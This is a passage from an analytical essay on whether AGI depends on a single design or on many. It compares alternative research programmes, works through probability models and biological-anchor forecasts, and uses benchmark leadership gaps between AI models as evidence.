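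One obstacle is that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta trained a network on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time largely prevented this. That solves a problem within the programme, but it has not yet produced an agent that competes with a language model at general work. Language models now also get a good deal of reinforcement learning after training on text, so the two approaches have moved closer together. They still differ in whether the agent needs the text at all and whether it goes on learning after release.

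Steven Byrnes expects AGI to work like the brain. In his account, most of the brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life, while a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, provides innate drives that steer the learning. He doubts that language models will get all the way to AGI, because they depend on human knowledge, whereas people developed language and science without any such text to copy. He also thinks the right algorithm might run on a gaming computer's graphics chip, in which case today's systems use far more computing power than necessary. But Byrnes is working on how to make such a machine safe, not on building one, so there is no prototype whose computing needs we could measure.

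Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon is the furthest from a neural network. It stores facts, goals and programs in one large graph. The programs look for patterns in the graph and rewrite them, and can also rewrite each other. One component uses logic to reason about uncertain information, another evolves small programs, and another selects which parts of the graph to focus on. Goertzel hopes that each will help when the others get stuck. He considers language models weak at long chains of reasoning and at real invention, and would use them as parts of a larger system. By 2025 the project had mainly produced software tools and small demonstrations.

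| Programme | What does the learning | What it learns from | Overlap with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Neural networks, so far mostly transformers | Predicting hidden parts of video | Architecture and learning rule |
| Sutton | Neural networks that keep learning | Rewards for its own actions | Part of the learning rule |
| Byrnes | Circuits like those of the cortex | Experience, steered by innate drives | Unknown |
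| Goertzel | A graph of symbols and programs, with neural networks attached | Logic, evolved programs and training | A language model can be one component |

The last column affects how many designs we count. V-JEPA 2 has a different objective from a language model but is built from transformer layers. If it led to AGI, it would be a second design if we count by objective, but another success for the transformer if we count by architecture. If Hyperon succeeded with a language model inside it, we would need to know how much the language model contributed. We could test that by replacing the language model with a much weaker one.

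### How to read their results

Suppose one of these programmes meets the bar for AGI at 1.5 times the cost of the best transformer system. If the two designs are essentially different, N(2) is at least 2, and the single-design view is false at a factor of 2. Timing would then explain much of the transformer's lead. A rival that cost a hundredth as much as the transformer would be much clearer evidence of lock-in, but N(2) might still be 1, with the rival as the only design counted.

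Success at a much higher cost would be harder to interpret. It would prove that a second route to AGI exists, but a rival that costs 100 times as much would not yet count towards N(10). Part of the difference might come from chips and software that people have tuned to transformers for years. If that tuning accounts for a factor of 20, the design itself is only 5 times as expensive. We would need to count operations as well as money, and check whether the gap shrinks as the rival grows.

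A failed attempt to build a rival is also evidence, and the better the attempt, the stronger the evidence. Say we start with a 50% chance that a rival can get within a factor of 2 of the most efficient design. If it can, a well-funded ten-year programme might have a 60% chance of proving it. If the programme fails, our 50% should drop to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. That is a real drop but far from a refutation, and a second failure by a different team would lower the estimate further. The size of the drop depends mostly on the 60% estimate, so it would help if each team stated in advance what it expects to achieve and with how much computing power.

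Now suppose the programme had so little money that, even if the design was good, it had only a 2% chance of showing that. Its failure would lower our confidence in the design only from 50% to 49.5%. Much the same is true of a rival that nobody has tried at scale. We would expect it to have no results whether it was hopeless or excellent, so the lack of results barely supports the single-design view. It doesn't support the many-designs view either, because nobody has measured how efficient the rival is at scale.

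These designs may remain untried partly because they did badly in small tests and experienced people gave up on them, which is some evidence against them. But small tests can favour the wrong design when another improves faster with scale, and experienced people were wrong about neural networks for decades.

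## What the number of designs changes in forecasts of AGI

If several designs can lead to AGI, researchers need to succeed with only one of them. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued along these lines in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), where they gave human-level AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2100.

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune describes three routes to AGI: putting an intelligent system together by hand, copying the brain in detail, or building an algorithm that produces intelligent systems by itself. He thinks copying the brain is unlikely to be the fastest, because it means simulating details that a more efficient machine could leave out. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) suggests that several "species of digital intelligence" may develop along entirely different routes, with none clearly dominant.

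### Five routes at 10% each

Suppose there are five routes, and each has a 10% chance of reaching AGI by some deadline. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of AGI is 41%.

Now suppose that all five need the same breakthrough, which has a 25% chance of happening in time, and that each route then has a 40% chance of success. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. But the chance of AGI is now

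0.25 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 23%

Adding more routes can't raise the chance of AGI here above 25%, whereas 22 independent routes with a 10% chance each would raise it to 90%. If the five routes are all the same design, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of AGI is 10%.

The three cases also differ in how much we should learn from a failure. If we find out that one route can't meet the deadline and the routes are independent, each remaining route still has a 10% chance. If the routes depend on a shared breakthrough, the failure is evidence that the breakthrough won't happen in time. The probability of the breakthrough drops from 25% to 0.15 ÷ 0.9, or about 17%, and the chance for each remaining route drops from 10% to about 7%.

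| Routes that have failed | Chance of AGI, independent routes | Chance of AGI, shared breakthrough | Chance of AGI, one design under five names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| 1 | 34% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 27% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 19% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Good news also changes the forecast more when teams depend on a shared breakthrough than when their routes are independent. If one team makes the shared breakthrough and the others can use it, the chance of AGI rises from 23% to 92%. If the chance of success on one of five independent routes rises from 10% to 40%, the chance of AGI rises only from 41% to 61%.

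The table assumes that we know for certain when a route has failed, which we rarely do.

Real routes are probably only partly independent. Two essentially different designs may need the same chips and investors, so a chip shortage would delay both. Two routes can also lead to the same design, as they would if Clune's engineers and his brain-copiers both ended up with the learning rule of the cortex. We therefore can't use N(2) as the number of independent routes.

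The argument also works only if we estimated each route separately. Someone who got 41% from a trend in AI progress has already included every route that might continue the trend, so learning that there are five routes is no reason to raise the estimate.

### Steps that must all succeed

We can also break a forecast into steps that must all succeed, which tends to give much lower numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiply the probabilities of steps in software, hardware and politics. Their estimates for each step, assuming the earlier ones succeed, range from 16% to 95%, and the product is 0.4%. They require more than AGI alone, since the system must do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

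Having several designs makes little difference to this product if they help with only one step. Suppose two designs each have an independent 16% chance of completing the least likely step. The chance that at least one does is 29%, which raises the product from 0.4% to about 0.7%. Even if that step were certain, the product would be only 2.5%.

Having several designs would matter more if they needed different steps. A design that ran on a tenth of the chips, for example, might not need a huge expansion of chip production, even if other designs do. The main question is whether the listed steps are necessary for AGI itself or only for today's approach to it.

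### Will the current design be enough?

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one of the main disagreements among experts is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling existing architectures or will need new approaches. Some experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) said their timelines were split between a short scenario and a long one, and depended on how AGI is achieved.

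Such a forecast has two peaks, and the number of designs affects the later one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the current design is enough and AGI arrives around 2030. If it isn't enough, someone who thinks only one design works may expect the search for it to last until perhaps 2060, while someone who thinks many designs work may expect a neglected one to produce AGI by 2040. Their average dates are 2045 and 2035, though neither considers their own average a likely year for AGI. They also agree about 2030, so asking them only about the next few years wouldn't reveal their disagreement.

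### Forecasts anchored on the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a long report on when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method, known as biological anchors, had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biological quantities such as the computation a brain performs.
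2. Estimate how fast the computation available for training is growing, counting cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms.
3. Find the year when the amount available reaches the amount needed.

Yudkowsky quotes one version of the calculation, in which a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ weights takes 10¹⁶ operations per training step and needs 10¹³ steps. That makes 10²⁹ operations, a million times the roughly 10²³ used to train GPT-3. If the computing power available for training grew tenfold every two years, it would reach that total in 12 years. A design that needed a thousandth as much would arrive six years earlier.

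Cotra combined several anchors. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky objected that a different design may use computation in a way that has nothing to do with the brain's. In a late 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he compared computation with electricity. We know in detail how people and computers use energy, and the amounts they use are unrelated. The huge difference in power use between AlphaGo and its human opponent fits his point. We don't know in the same detail how AGI will use computation, and Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with the brain looks reasonable only because of this ignorance. If learning how the first AGI works would make us trust the comparison less, whatever the details were, we should already trust it less now.

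Ngo doubted that more knowledge always pushes in the direction Yudkowsky expects. He had once been persuaded by the argument that AI would advance suddenly because humans did. After studying the details, he concluded that the human jump came partly from a sharp cultural shift that wouldn't recur when we train AIs. Yudkowsky answered that AI has other advantages, such as running on more and more hardware, which brains can't do. Ngo replied that it was hard to give a trained network more computation while it ran. That was true in 2021 but is much less true today, because models can now reason at length before they answer.

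Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI other than by adding layers to existing networks. He didn't share them because he thought publishing a correct idea would be harmful and publishing an incorrect one would prove nothing, so nobody could check how much computation his alternative would need. His objection is a good reason to widen the range of possible dates, but a weaker reason to shift that range earlier or later.

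The history of such forecasts also suggests a wide range. Hans Moravec projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010, according to Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. That date was too early, and Cotra's median now looks too late.

Cotra's defenders answered that the method gives an estimate closer to an upper bound than a best guess. If one route to AGI takes 10²⁹ operations, the most efficient design takes no more than that, and further designs can only lower the minimum. This defence is strong on the many-designs view, but on the single-design view it works only if the estimate is based on the right design. Otherwise, even 10²⁹ operations might not be enough.

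Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), calling its premises impressively correct but its conclusion about twenty years too late. Most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. Later dates now come mainly from people who expect the current approach to fail, the opposite of what she assumed.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithms. Relying mainly on one study of an image-recognition task, Cotra expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual rate was closer to 200%. Over six years, training becomes about 5 times as efficient at 30% a year and about 730 times as efficient at 200%.

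Yudkowsky was therefore right that AI would come sooner than the brain-based estimate suggested. But he expected the speedup to come from a different design, and so far most of it has come from improvements to familiar kinds of neural networks.

### From effective compute to dates

Forecasters now rely more on the measured progress of existing systems. Some extrapolate the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Others use effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10.

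We can use these rates to convert a cost ratio into a delay. Suppose two designs have the same budget, but one needs ten times as much compute to reach AGI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for both, the less efficient design arrives a year later. If it gets the new hardware and the money but none of the algorithmic progress, its compute grows only 3.75-fold a year and the delay is longer:

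| Cost ratio | Delay if algorithms improve equally | Delay if only the better design's algorithms improve, measured from its arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 21 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 42 months |

The last column assumes that the ratio applies when the better design reaches AGI. A design 100 times as expensive would reach AGI within four years of the better one, if the trends continued and somebody paid for it. While compute grows this fast, even inefficient designs can affect forecasts. If growth in spending stopped, the delays would be much longer.

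Effective compute doesn't directly measure ability. Genewein and colleagues say that predicting how compute translates into ability is the harder part of the forecast. Models soon reach the top score on any one test, so researchers measure ability over long periods by combining many tests into a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines more than 50 tests.

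The leading score on such an index comes from the best model available, whatever its design, so the number of designs doesn't affect the calculation. The number matters if progress in the leading design stalls. On the many-designs view, another design may take over after a delay like those in the table, while on the single-design view, every developer is stuck until someone solves the problem. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. These make a sudden stall less likely on either view, but they might all run into the same limit.

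### How long can a leader stay ahead?

If there is only one efficient design, the first developer to find it might keep it secret and stay far ahead, since no other design could match it, or rivals might copy it within months. If there are many, a rival can also catch up by finding a different one. The number of designs therefore matters to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

The number of designs has less effect on how long a leader stays ahead when the leader's design is easier to copy. Suppose rivals have a 20% chance each year of copying it, so they need 5 years on average. If they also have an independent 20% chance each year of succeeding with another design, their combined chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% and the average falls to 2.8 years. But if the chance of copying is 90% a year, the average is about 1.1 years with or without the other design. When copying is easy, we can therefore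 learn almost nothing about the number of designs from the length of a lead.

Models now hold the lead only briefly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks each, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but in some of those changes a model replaced another from the same company. OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024, first with o1-mini and, after 96 days, with o1. In 2025 its o3-pro and GPT-5 led for a combined 119 days before its GPT-5 Pro took over. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the increase is not statistically significant.

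How far open models trail closed ones is a better measure of how quickly others catch up. Anyone can download an open model's weights, while developers keep a closed model's weights private. For each day between January and late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date when no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three between January 2023 and October 2025. The 2026 lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. The score gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

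The true lag may be longer. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. On a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, open models trailed by about seven months. Epoch AI found in a separate comparison that Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

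The gap may also have changed since May. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called the two months before late August a breakout period for open models. They judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue growth.

Short gaps fit the single-design view because most of these companies train close relatives of the transformer, read the same papers and buy similar chips. They also fit the many-designs view, because designs that need slightly different amounts of compute would arrive at slightly different times. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 2.2. A rival with an essentially different design that needed about twice as much compute would trail by about as much as an open transformer does now.

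Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. This transfers some of what the leader's model has learned without revealing how its developers built it, and the follower can use a different design. If distillation is what keeps the gap between leader and follower small, the gap is weak evidence that the follower could have reached the same ability alone, with any design.

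To learn more from the gaps, we would have to compare the leader's design with the follower's. The hybrid Kimi K3 is an obvious case to study, but the developers of the closed models ahead of it don't publish enough about their designs. A small lag would be much better evidence for the many-designs view if the follower had an essentially different design and hadn't trained on the leader's outputs. A long lead could favour the single-design view if well-funded rivals tried other designs and caught up only after they learned the leader's secret. GPT-4's 352-day lead doesn't meet that condition, because its rivals were also training transformers and may have needed time to buy enough chips.
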